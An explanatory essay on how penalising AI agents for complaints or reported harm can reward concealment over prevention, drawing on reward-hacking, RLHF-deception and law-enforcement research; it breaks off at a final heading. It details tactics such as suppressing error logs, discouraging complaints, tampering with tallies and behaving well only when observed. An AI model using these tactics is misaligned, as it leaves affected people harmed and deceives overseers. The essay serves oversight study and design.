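# Perverse incentives when an AI is penalised for measured or reported harm

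## What is the difference between penalising harm and penalising signs of harm?

A perverse incentive is a reward or punishment that has results its designers did not want, sometimes more of what they set out to prevent. One can arise when designers try to keep an AI system from hurting people by taking points off its score. Harm here means that a person or thing ends up worse off, whether or not anyone notices or says so. Designers cannot score that directly, so they have to use harm signals, meaning anything observable that people take as evidence of harm, such as a complaint, a cry, a sensor alarm or a low rating. A system that loses points for harm signals can keep its points either by doing less harm or by leaving the harm in place and reducing the number of signals.

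*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early version of the problem, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, the robot might disable its own vision, cover the messes with something opaque, or hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new ones. The paper calls this reward hacking, meaning behaviour that satisfies the formal score but defeats its purpose. Hiding differs from the other tricks because it improves the robot's score by preventing people from reporting messes, rather than by blocking its camera.

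### Agents, rewards and penalties

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. It may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model with access to email and a bank account. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In modern systems, that rule is contained in the numerical settings of a neural network, so people cannot simply read it. A reward is a number that scores what the agent did, and a penalty is an amount subtracted from that number.

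Reinforcement learning is training by such scores. The agent tries things, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it after the model has learned to predict text, often with scores derived from human ratings. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) stresses that conduct never reflected in a score has no effect on the training. Developers may also give the model written rules, which do change what it does, but on this account only scored behaviour shapes how the model acts on them.

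Some agents can learn about the harm they cause only through the penalty. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a design in which the agent starts out knowing nothing about its side effects, the changes it causes that its task did not call for. People or other sources of feedback penalise each side effect in proportion to its severity, and the agent may have no other way to observe it. Such an agent cannot distinguish a side effect that draws no feedback from the absence of a side effect.

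### From the noise to the penalty

Suppose an assistant AI arranges building work for its owner, booking the contractors, setting their hours and choosing the machines. The noise keeps five neighbours awake. An overseer, the person or system that reads harm signals and sets the penalty, takes points off the assistant's score for each complaint. The neighbours are affected persons, meaning people whom the agent's actions may harm, whether or not they own or use it. They did not choose the assistant and cannot switch it off, so they can do little except complain.

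Several steps lie between the drilling and the lost points, and each step after the harm can fail.

| Step | In the example | How it can fail while the neighbours still lie awake |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The assistant books drilling for the early morning | |
| Harm | Five neighbours lose sleep | |
| Reaction | They feel tired and angry, and blame the drilling | A neighbour puts the bad night down to the heat |
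| Report or sensor reading | They write to complain, or a noise meter trips | Nobody knows where to write; the meter hangs on the wrong wall |
| Overseer's belief | The overseer reads the complaint and concludes that the work is hurting people | The message sits unread, or a reassuring summary outweighs it |
| Penalty | The overseer deducts points | The tally misses an entry |

All the failures in the right-hand column can happen by accident, but the assistant can also cause them. If it did, nobody could distinguish the result from an uneventful night by looking at the score alone.

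The overseer hopes for quieter work, such as a later start, a less noisy machine, or hand tools near the party wall. These changes reduce the harm itself, and the complaints stop because the neighbours can sleep. Penalties can have this effect. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) compares matched tasks, with and without a harm penalty, in which language-model agents do favours for one another. Under the penalty, which came with repeated feedback about harm, some agents responded as a designer would want. They went on helping but chose safer means, such as a dedicated setting or narrower permissions. Others made no change at all, and in one case a safe favour went undone, which was a small loss. These are individual examples, so they do not show how often each response occurs.

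Quieter work may be slow or expensive, though, and there are four other ways to keep the number of complaints down, none of which helps the neighbours sleep better. Which of them are worthwhile depends on how slow or expensive each is compared with quieter work.

The assistant can withhold information. It doesn't tell the neighbours who ordered the work or how long it will last, so they don't know who to write to, and it leaves the early starts out of its progress reports to the overseer. This is concealment, which means making the overseer less likely to notice existing harm.

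Or it can discourage complaints by answering each one with a long form, or by warning that objections will delay the builders and so prolong the noise. The neighbours still know what is keeping them awake and who is responsible, but they stop complaining.

An assistant penalised for complaints can avoid the people affected. Any conversation with a neighbour might end in a complaint, so the assistant stops taking the neighbours' calls, including one asking whether the builders could look at a burst pipe. Avoiding them leaves the original harm in place and may add a new one, since the people most likely to complain can also be people who need help.

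Finally, it can change how the neighbours react. It might persuade them that all building work is this loud or that the weather is causing their bad nights, or it might charm them so much that complaining feels petty. This can be hard to distinguish from real help. Earplugs that let the neighbours sleep do reduce the harm, even though the drilling is as loud as before. A box of chocolates might improve their mood, but they would still be awake at five.

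An assistant with access to the tally could go further and delete entries from it. This is tampering, which means interfering with the instrument or record that someone uses to compute a reward or penalty. Amodei and colleagues find tampering especially worrying when a human is part of the reward mechanism, because the agent then has a reason to coerce or harm that person to get its reward.

The overseer's judgement can become less reliable without any tampering. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that companies often evaluate deployed agents by task completion and by how often users disapprove of their actions. A tired overseer approves quickly, and may accept an explanation because it reads fluently. If training treats that approval as a success, it can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next approval even quicker. In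 the building case, the overseer would receive all the neighbours' letters, but would read them alongside a polished account of how well the work was going.

### Why overseers rely on signals at all

Distress cannot be observed directly, so the penalty can't simply be tied to lost sleep instead of complaints. A microphone measures sound, but the same sound wakes one person and not another. Even if every neighbour wore a sleep tracker, it would not show how they felt the next day. People also fail to notice some of their own losses. A neighbour who does badly at an interview after a week of broken nights may never connect the two.

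Another obstacle is the time that evaluation takes. Amodei and colleagues imagine scoring the cleaning robot by how happy a user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Doing this for every training example is impractical, so designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. In theory, there is always some reward function, defined only on the agent's actions and observations, that is equivalent to rewarding the true objective. But Amodei and colleagues add that such a function often depends on complicated long-term relationships between events and is too hard to use in practice.

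Signals from people also have an advantage because they cover harms nobody thought of. A designer who worries about a vase can deduct points for knocking it over, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every kind of damage in advance. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose makers carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians, but which soaks them by driving fast through puddles. The makers' rules did not mention puddles, but a soaked pedestrian can still complain. Impact measures, formulas that score how much an agent has changed the world, are one attempt to do without such feedback, but a complaint is often the first evidence of unforeseen harm to people.

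Hospitals can miss much of the harm their patients suffer even when no AI is involved. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events*, the inspector general's office of the US health department checked whether hospitals' incident reports or other surveillance had captured harm events identified in its earlier study. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports the figures. The earlier study found that 299 of 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, had suffered harm events. The hospitals answered surveys on 266 events. Their systems had not captured 49% of these, and the inspectors could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and for 18%, recording such events was not the hospital's standard practice.

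Much of the harm went unrecorded because people did not recognise it or did not write it down, and those reasons involve no cover-up. In such a hospital, an agent penalised only for recorded events would escape a large share of its penalties without doing anything to avoid them, and nothing in its training would indicate this.

A gap of that kind is a measurement error, and attaching a penalty to the measure makes it worse by creating an incentive to widen it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) points out that even a genuine regularity can depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative social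 indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

On an ordinary street, complaints about building noise probably track lost sleep fairly well, because nobody is trying to change the number of complaints. Once an assistant's score depends on that number, the assistant has a reason to lower it, and a low count may mean either that residents slept well or that the assistant kept them from complaining.

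### Learned and planned behaviour

An assistant can learn to do this without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose its training consists of many building jobs, and by chance it puts up a notice with a telephone number on some of them but not others. The jobs without a notice bring fewer complaints and higher scores, so training makes the assistant slightly more likely to leave out the notice each time. Eventually it omits the notice routinely. It need not aim to keep the neighbours ignorant, or even represent their ignorance anywhere in its network.

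*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent learned from reports. The agent could take a hiding action that left another party waiting but always produced the report "fine", and it came to hide on almost every step. The experimenters supplied this action and made it rewarding, so the result shows what the agent learned when given such an opportunity, not how often such opportunities arise.

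Baum and colleagues make the general argument by comparing two policies. In terms of the building work, one assistant always keeps the noise down, and a conditional one does so only where someone would notice. On jobs where the noise would register, both are quiet and neither loses a point. Jobs that nobody scores don't affect training. The assistants' scores can therefore differ only on scored jobs where the noise goes unregistered. If loud work is the only way to finish such a job on time, the always-quiet assistant misses the deadline and the reward, while the conditional assistant gets the reward. Training therefore makes the conditional policy more likely, and the effect is stronger the more training rewards finishing the task. Baum and colleagues compare this to drivers who slow down for a speed camera and speed up after it.

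The argument holds only if the agent can tell, at least roughly, when someone would notice a violation, and if some scored jobs can be completed only through an unnoticed violation. Baum and colleagues also concede that a policy which never checks whether anyone is watching is simpler, and that a preference for simplicity in training would favour it. They claim that rewards push in a particular direction, but do not say how strong the push is or that every trained model ends up behaving differently depending on whether anyone is watching.

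A capable agent can reach the same behaviour by reasoning, even on its first job and with no history of reward for it. A language model that knows each complaint lowers its score, and knows something about people, can trace the steps from noise to penalty and look for the easiest one to interrupt. Habits learned in training tend to stay close to what was rewarded there, whereas a model that plans can find a method that no training job contained, such as persuading the residents' association to collect complaints only once a year. Unlike a habit, the plan may appear in the model's written reasoning, where an overseer could read it. The two origins can also mix, because training that rewards a low complaint count also rewards whatever reasoning produced it, and a plan that worked on one job can become routine on the next.

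## When does hiding harm cost an agent less than preventing it?

An agent that acts only to maximise its score will choose whichever response loses it the fewest points. For the assistant that arranges building work, the choice between drilling quietly and hiding the noise is therefore a comparison of costs. Each option has a cost of its own, such as delay, money or a missed reward for finishing on time, and each leaves some number of reports to expect:

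total cost = cost of the option + (penalty per report × expected number of reports)

The neighbours' lost sleep counts only through the reports it produces.

### Five neighbours and four options

In a hypothetical example, early drilling keeps five neighbours awake, and each has a 60% chance of complaining, so the overseer can expect three complaints. If the assistant chooses quieter work, everyone can sleep, but it loses 20 points.

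The assistant can give up 8 points to partly hide its role by keeping its name off notices and giving vague answers. This cuts each neighbour's chance of complaining to 10%, or half a complaint on average across all of them. It can give up 16 points to hide its role completely, for example by booking the job through a firm where nobody reads complaints, so that none reach the overseer.

| Option | Cost of the option | Neighbours awake | Expected complaints | Total at 10 points per complaint | Total at 20 points per complaint | Total at 10 points per person harmed |
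|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Prevent the noise | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hide partly | 8 | 5 | 0.5 | 13 | 18 | 58 |
| Hide completely | 16 | 5 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 66 |

At 10 points per complaint, the agent loses the fewest points by partly hiding the harm. It loses 13 points on average, compared with 20 for prevention. Complaints fall from three per job to an average of 0.5. The overseer may conclude that the penalty is working and double it to eliminate the remaining complaints. At 20 points per complaint, the agent loses 18 points on average with partial hiding and 16 with complete hiding, so it switches to complete hiding. The overseer then stops receiving the occasional complaint that might have revealed the problem.

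Without any way to hide harm, the assistant would lose fewer points by preventing it than by doing nothing if the penalty were above 6⅔ points per complaint. If it can partially hide harm, the penalty has to exceed 24 points, because partial hiding saves 12 points compared with prevention but still leaves half a complaint (12 ÷ ½ = 24). If it can hide harm completely, no penalty is large enough to make prevention the better option, because the assistant loses only 16 points by hiding and has no complaints to be penalised for.

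In the table, a higher penalty leaves the harm unchanged. It can increase the harm when the assistant is able to reduce the noise, but not end it, for only a few points. Suppose the assistant loses 4 points for laying rubber mats under the machines, which leave two neighbours awake instead of five. At 5 points per complaint, it loses 10 points in total with the mats and 10.5 with partial hiding, so it lays the mats. At 10 points per complaint, it loses 16 with the mats, 13 with partial hiding and 14 with both, so it chooses partial hiding alone. Doubling the penalty therefore leaves three more neighbours awake.

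The last column of the table replaces the penalty on complaints with a charge of 10 points for each person harmed, whether or not that person complains. Prevention then immediately becomes the option that loses the fewest points, at 20 against 50 or more for every other option. Hiding uses up points without reducing the charge. This scheme is hard to put into practice because the overseer would have to find out who lost sleep without relying on complaints.

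### High fines and the effort to escape them

Economists who study law enforcement have studied much the same comparison, with fines in place of lost points. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. If offenders are risk neutral, caring only about the average outcome, a 50% chance of a $1,000 fine deters them as much as a 1% chance of a $50,000 fine. Catching offenders takes police and courts, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. Becker concluded that, for such offenders, society loses least when the chance of conviction is very small and the fine is correspondingly large.

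Becker did not think that most real offenders were indifferent to risk. The crime data he cited suggested that they respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and for such people the best policy avoids both extremes. Standard learning agents fit the assumption better, because classical reinforcement learning maximises return without regard to risk, as Leike, Martic and colleagues note in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Becker's argument is also appealing because reading complaints takes up an overseer's time. An overseer who read one complaint in ten and deducted ten times as many points for it would avoid most of the reading and leave the assistant's expected penalty unchanged.

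A related rule, from Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), sets the best fine at the harm divided by the probability of catching the offender. If each neighbour's lost sleep counts as 10 points of harm and 60% of neighbours complain, the penalty is 16.7 points per complaint. But at that penalty the assistant loses 16 points by hiding the harm completely, 16.3 by hiding it partially and 20 by preventing it. The correction fails because it treats the 60% as fixed, while the assistant can change it. Polinsky and Shavell say that they make this simplification, and acknowledge that high sanctions may lead people to work harder at avoiding detection.

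*Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) models offenders who can pay to reduce their chance of being caught. Because of what they spend on this, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) illustrates the incentive to avoid detection with a $100,000 fine. Cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to the offender, and doubling the fine makes the same cut worth $2,000.

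Malik objects to very high fines because they cause waste, not because they increase crime. In the neighbours example, the assistant spends 8 points on hiding under the lower penalty and 16 under the higher one, and neither amount helps the neighbours sleep. Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, examine whether crime itself rises, using a model close to that example. Their offender minimises the probability of detection times the sanction, plus the cost of avoiding detection. If the authority's effort stays the same, a higher sanction makes the remaining offenders hide more but still deters some people from offending. Crime can rise only if the authority also cuts its own effort in response. They also describe the evidence that tougher enforcement deters crime as abundant, so the theory gives no reason to expect penalties to fail in general. An overseer would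 face the equivalent danger if it raised the penalty, saw fewer complaints and stopped looking so carefully.

Becker's high fines can also remain right when offenders hide. Langlais (2008), in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, extends Malik's model to a case in which offenders' avoidance and public spending on detection reinforce each other. If offenders' efforts to hide respond more to how often the authorities punish than to how severely, the maximum fine is always socially efficient. An agent of that sort would hide less under rare checks with large deductions than under frequent checks with small ones. In the same model, a more repressive policy can lead to fewer arrests but more crimes, so arrest figures can mislead anyone who judges the policy by them. Likewise, in the neighbours' table, expected complaints fall from 3 to 0.5 to 0 as the penalty rises from 0 to 10 to 20, but five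 people lie awake at every penalty level.

*Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud* (Baha, 2022) models a repeated contest in which a fraudster can invest in new ways to hide and an inspector can invest in new ways to detect fraud. Whoever invested last has the advantage, but only the fraudster knows for certain who that is. The longer the inspector goes without detecting fraud, the more likely she thinks it is that her methods have stopped working. When hiding brings little gain, neither side invests and fraud stays detectable. Heavier penalties increase the gain from hiding, and above a certain level they can raise the average amount of fraud, because penalties don't deter fraud that can't be detected.

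Baha proposes detecting fraud more often and punishing it less each time, which is nearly the reverse of Becker's remedy. The fraudster's expected penalty can stay the same, but the inspector notices sooner when detections stop if they used to be frequent. She then updates her methods more quickly, which makes new ways of hiding less worthwhile. This is a reason for an overseer to read more than one letter in ten. If letters normally arrive every week, an overseer who reads them all can take a month without one as a warning, while an overseer who reads only a few a year can learn very little from the same gap.

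These results come from models and depend on assumptions about costs and information. Baha does cite studies of customs and taxation in which closer government monitoring made it attractive to switch to methods the authorities could not detect. Those studies support the general mechanism, though they concern closer monitoring rather than larger penalties.

### The absent supervisor

An early experiment with learning agents isolated the case in which an agent can escape a penalty without giving anything up. Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built a set of gridworlds, simple simulated grids on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In the one they called the absent supervisor, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for every step. The short route crosses a yellow tile, where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise.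 The program sets the supervisor's presence at random before each run, with equal chances, and the agent can see the result.

Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to take the long route every time, so they kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that deducted the 30 points for every crossing. They trained two learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. The long route earns the agent a higher score only if the supervisor is present and the detour adds fewer than 30 steps.

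Leike and colleagues expected this failure, because neither algorithm had a way to handle a goal missing from its reward. The networks were also very small, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, as a clear case of training that taught an agent to follow a rule only when observed. Leike and colleagues compared the agent's behaviour to that of the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. The agent in this world cannot make the supervisor leave, but they also mention a version by the researcher Stuart Armstrong in which the supervisor sees only part of the grid and the agent can block the view. That version is closer to what the building assistant does.

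"AI Safety Gridworlds" suggests two remedies. One is an extra training penalty for any link between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence. The other is randomised inspection, an idea it traces to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates always feel that someone may be watching. In the gridworld, an agent that could not tell whether the supervisor was there would face an average penalty of 15 points for crossing the tile, so the long route would score better whenever it added fewer than 15 steps. Random timing alone is not enough, because the supervisor's presence was already random in the original experiment and the agents exploited it by checking before they moved.

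### What makes prevention the cheaper choice

The same idea applies to the building work. Suppose that after the job the overseer has a 10% chance of phoning each neighbour to ask how they slept, and counts a bad night as a complaint if the neighbour has not already complained. Complete hiding no longer brings the expected number of complaints to zero, because the calls find half a case on average. At 20 points per complaint, the agent now loses 26 points by hiding completely and 27 by hiding partially, so it does better by preventing the harm. Prevention is the best option at any penalty above about 12.6 points, whereas before the calls no penalty was high enough.

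Becker's rare checks and large penalties also work again. With only a 1% chance of a call to each neighbour, the assistant loses the fewest points by preventing harm if the penalty is above 80 points. All this depends on the neighbours answering truthfully and the assistant being unable to predict or influence the checks. If it can find out whom the overseer will ring, or threaten neighbours who might speak up, it can again hide harm and lose few points.

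The overseer can also favour prevention by reducing the number of points the agent loses by choosing it. If an extra week means the agent loses 12 points by working quietly instead of 20, prevention is its best option at any penalty above 8 points, even though it could still hide the harm completely. A tight deadline has the opposite effect.

Sanchirico argues that punishing hiding is partly self-defeating. Suppose, again at 20 points per complaint, that the overseer discovers hiding 20% of the time and deducts 30 points for it. This raises the assistant's expected loss from complete hiding by 6 points to 22, which is more than it would lose through prevention. But if the assistant can give up 2 more points to remove the traces and cut the chance of discovery to 5%, the expected loss from complete hiding falls to 19.5, which is again less than the loss from prevention. A penalty for removing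 traces would then give the assistant a reason to conceal that as well. In theory, each further layer of cover-up would need a heavier punishment than the one before, and Sanchirico doubts that any court could tell the layers apart.

Sanchirico would keep some punishment for cover-ups but put more weight on making them less effective, so that each unit of effort does less to reduce the chance of detection. For example, destroying documents achieves little if employees have secretly kept copies to bargain with. Merely making concealment more laborious can backfire, because offenders may work harder at it. The overseer's telephone calls fit this advice, since an agent can't stop a neighbour from answering the phone by putting more effort into a false complaints address. Another approach is to make disclosure more attractive by lowering the penalty for agents that report their own harm.

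Repetition can also favour hiding harm over preventing it. If the assistant loses 16 points setting up the false complaints address, and the address completely hides the harm on every later job, then over ten jobs it loses 16 points in total by hiding the harm and 200 by preventing it. A quiet drill bought once and used on every job would narrow that gap, whereas a later start loses time on each job. The assistant therefore has less reason to build elaborate means of hiding one-off harms than routine ones, unless it already has the means from earlier work.

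The figures so far assume that the assistant is indifferent to deceiving people. If training has made it reluctant to deceive, and that reluctance is equivalent to 5 points per job, complete hiding totals 21 points, and partial hiding reaches 20, the same as prevention, once the penalty is 14 points. Above that penalty, prevention has the lowest total even without telephone calls. If the reluctance were equivalent to only 3 points, complete hiding would total 19, and the assistant would still choose it under a high enough penalty.

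## How do agents come to withhold information about the harm they do?

Training can weaken an agent's reluctance to deceive when the people who score it see only part of what it did. For instance, the building assistant's owner may judge each job from a progress report and give better scores to reports that leave out the early starts, even if she values honesty and believes she is rewarding it.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

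Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two attempts at a task and pick the better one. A program fits a scoring rule to many such choices, and developers train the model to score well under that rule. The usual theory of RLHF assumes that people know what happened in the attempts they compare. But an agent that runs commands on a computer does much of its work where people don't see it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF teaches an agent under partial observability, where an agent or overseer sees only part of what is happening.

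In their model, the agent sees everything, while the human evaluator sees only some trace of it, such as a log. She assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced the log. She then estimates the run's value by averaging the values of those possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and tends to prefer the run with the higher estimate. The standard algorithm ignores her uncertainty and treats her choices as judgments of the events themselves. Given enough comparisons, and if the same events always produce the same log, it learns a scoring rule that measures how good a run looks to her.

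Lang and colleagues describe the gap between looks and reality with two quantities:

overestimate = apparent value − true value, or zero if that is negative

underestimate = true value − apparent value, or zero if that is negative

Lang and colleagues average the evaluator's overestimate and underestimate over an agent's runs and compare the trained policy with the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases the average overestimate and also looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does. It shows overjustification if it reduces the average underestimate, which leaves the evaluator better informed, but does worse work than the best policy. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting proving how hard he worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

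Under their main theorem, if training settles on a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy does not look best to the evaluator, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The trained policy looks better than the best one but is worse, so the difference between apparent and true value must be greater for the trained policy. This is possible only if the evaluator overestimates more or underestimates less. Deceptive inflation counts as deception even without intent, because Lang and colleagues adopt a definition of deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth.

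### A failed installation that leaves no trace

In one worked example, an agent sets up software on a user's computer. It earns 1 point for installing the graphics card driver. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, which lets programs use the card for general computation. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can attempt the installation with normal logging or with an extra instruction that suppresses error messages. The log shows a success either way. The evaluator would deduct a further r points for a hidden failure if she knew of it.

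When the installation fails and the log shows the error, the run is worth 1 − 5 = −4 points, and the evaluator can see that. When it fails and the agent has suppressed the error, the log mentions only the driver. An agent that stopped after the driver would have left exactly the same log. Let p be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability she gives to a hidden failure when she sees such a log. Stopping is worth 1 point and a hidden failure is worth −4 − r, so the log looks to her as if it is worth

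(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4 − r) = 1 − p(5 + r)

Hiding a failure looks better than showing it if this is more than −4, which is the case when

p < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 5 the threshold is 5/10, or 0.5, and with r = 15 it is 5/20, or 0.25. Suppose an evaluator thinks a hidden failure is 40% likely. At r = 5 the uninformative log looks worth −3 to her, compared with −4 for a log that shows the error, so training favours suppressing the error. At r = 15 the uninformative log looks worth −7, so training favours showing the error. If she doesn't mind hidden failures at all, r is zero and the agent learns to hide them unless she is certain that one occurred.

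A heavier penalty therefore helps here, because the evaluator deducts points for a suspicious silence and the agent can't avoid the deduction by keeping quiet. The building assistant was penalised for complaints, so raising the penalty pushed it towards hiding.

The evaluator also deducts those points from agents that had nothing to hide. If an agent installs the driver, sees that CUDA is unlikely to work and sensibly stops, it leaves the same log as one that failed and covered it up. She cannot tell the two apart, so every increase in r lowers her estimate of both. Stopping is the best choice whenever CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing. The table applies Lang and colleagues' formulas to a 10% chance of installation and an evaluator with 40% suspicion.

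| What the agent does after the driver | True average value at r = 5 | Apparent value at r = 5 | True average value at r = 15 | Apparent value at r = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −3 | 1 | −7 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | −7 | −1.6 | −16 | −5.2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

At r = 5 the agent learns to try the installation and hide the likely failure. At r = 15 it learns to try the installation openly, even though it will probably fail, because only a visible attempt proves there was no hidden one. This is overjustification, and the result is 3.5 points worse than stopping. No value of r makes the agent stop, because a hidden attempt always looks better than stopping. Stopping always leaves the suspicious log, while a hidden attempt leaves it only after a failure and occasionally produces a visible success.

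The building assistant's owner faces the same difficulty with a report that mentions no trouble with the neighbours. If she comes to distrust short reports, she will mark down the honest ones too, and the assistant may respond with hours of sound recordings she doesn't want to hear.

Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by training on choices from a simulated evaluator, and the agent switched from hiding to logging exactly where the formula predicted. They then corrected the learning algorithm to account for what the evaluator could see and what she believed. In three of four test cases, the corrected algorithm found the best policy where the standard one had not, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the fourth case, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so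 the algorithm can't learn from her choices how she values each kind of success separately. It could wrongly infer that she places a high value on successes with suppressed errors, and more feedback of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

Lang and colleagues' model makes two simplifications that matter for other agents. It keeps the evaluator's suspicion fixed, whereas a real owner who discovered one suppressed error would read the next bare log differently. Its agent can also only affect what the log contains, which leaves out AI systems that directly give people false accounts of how their work turned out. One remedy they mention is to combine easy judgements based on partial logs with some more demanding ones based on all the facts. For the CUDA agent, a full inspection would distinguish the hidden failure from the sensible decision to stop, so the evaluator could penalise only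 the hiding.

### An early experiment with human evaluators

A simulated evaluator does whatever the simulation specifies. To test whether real people would be misled, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two language models and paid people to judge their output. The models were small even for the time, with about 7 billion parameters each.

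Wen and colleagues trained two models. One chose between two answers to questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and wrote an argument for its choice. The other wrote programs for APPS, a set of coding problems. They trained one version of the question-answering model against an automatic imitation of human judgement built from ratings of such arguments, and another version against one built from general preferences between chatbots. A pilot study showed that people evaluating programs mostly relied on a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for any program that passed the two easiest tests. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output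 came from before or after the training.

The training raised people's approval rate for the outputs by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the setup, but barely improved how often the outputs were right. Wen and colleagues also measured the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right, on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY with the reward built from ratings of arguments, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS.

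The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after the model was trained, and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain why they missed errors. Training had changed the outputs. The trained question-answering model invented statistics that readers found authoritative, and it stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained coding model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs, so students had to rely on their own tests, which wrong programs passed. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flaws in the reward were the cause, rather than training in general.

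The experiment did not involve harm or a penalty for it, but it is relevant because an evaluator with three minutes and a long passage is in much the same position as an owner with a progress report. A model that learns to make the evaluator accept wrong answers could learn in the same way to hide a bad night from the owner. The short time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, and Wen and colleagues did not test how the result changes with more or less capable evaluators.

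More recent evidence comes from observing models at work. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported from its own observations and incidents shared by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, tended to cheat and conceal misbehaviour. This shows concealment in a system far more capable than earlier ones, but it doesn't isolate the cause as a controlled comparison would. METR found it reassuring that the behaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught it, because more worrying tendencies would then probably be noticed too.

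Researchers have found that penalising a model's visible reasoning can remove signs of misconduct from that reasoning without stopping the misconduct. METR considers OpenAI's decision not to train against visible reasoning a good practice because it reduces the pressure on models to conceal their intentions.

### When a loyal assistant limits what its owner sees

An agent may also withhold information without any wish to protect its score. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study an assistant that shares its human's reward but has to learn what that reward is, because only the human knows. An action interferes with the human's observations if another available action would have the same effect on the world and would give her strictly more information. Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant that shares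 her reward sometimes should interfere, for three separate reasons.

One reason agents withhold information is that they know something the human doesn't and have no better way of telling her. Suppose the building assistant can't write to its owner and can only choose which contractors' quotes to leave on her desk. She knows that it removes quotes from firms it has found unreliable. A missing quote hides a price from her but tells her that the assistant found the firm unreliable, which is more useful. This can happen even when the human makes the best possible use of what she sees. Emmons and colleagues show that the paradox disappears if one considers the assistant's whole policy, including what its omissions convey, because there is then always an ideal arrangement without interference.

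An assistant may also withhold information to learn what the human prefers. Suppose she has to choose between a quiet drill and a fast one, and the quiet one is discounted so heavily that she would buy it whatever her preferences. The assistant would then learn nothing about them from her choice. If it hid the discount, she would choose based on whether she values quiet or speed, and the assistant could use that knowledge on every later job. However, she might pay too much for this drill. The incentive to hide the discount arises when the human picks whatever gives the best immediate outcome. It goes away if she can tell the assistant her preferences directly, or if she takes into account what it will learn from her choices.

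Finally, people can make more mistakes when they have more information. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of a decision maker who usually picks the better option but sometimes picks a worse one. If she makes more mistakes when she has all the facts, an assistant whose goal is to help her choose well may suppress some of them to make the decision easier. For example, an owner might pick the right contractor from a one-page comparison but the wrong one from forty pages of specifications.

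Emmons and colleagues call all this interference rather than deception. A human who knows the assistant's policy is less certain of the facts than she could have been, but her probabilities can still be accurate. In the CUDA example, however, the evaluator's suspicion need not match how often the agent hides failures, and the agent gains from the mismatch. Interference also has a downside for the loyal assistant, because it destroys information the human could have used. In experiments by Emmons and colleagues, the incentive to interfere grew with the amount of private information the assistant had to convey.

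These results make omissions weaker evidence of bad motives than they first appear, though how much weaker depends on the agent. A language model can usually write to its owner and ask what she wants, so it has little need to signal through missing documents or test her preferences by hiding discounts. It still has reason to be brief, since leaving forty routine deliveries out of a report may help the owner notice the one letter from a neighbour. Omitting that letter, however, protects the assistant's score. An overseer with access to the full record could check whether the omissions consistently favour the agent.

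### Recorded cases and plain error

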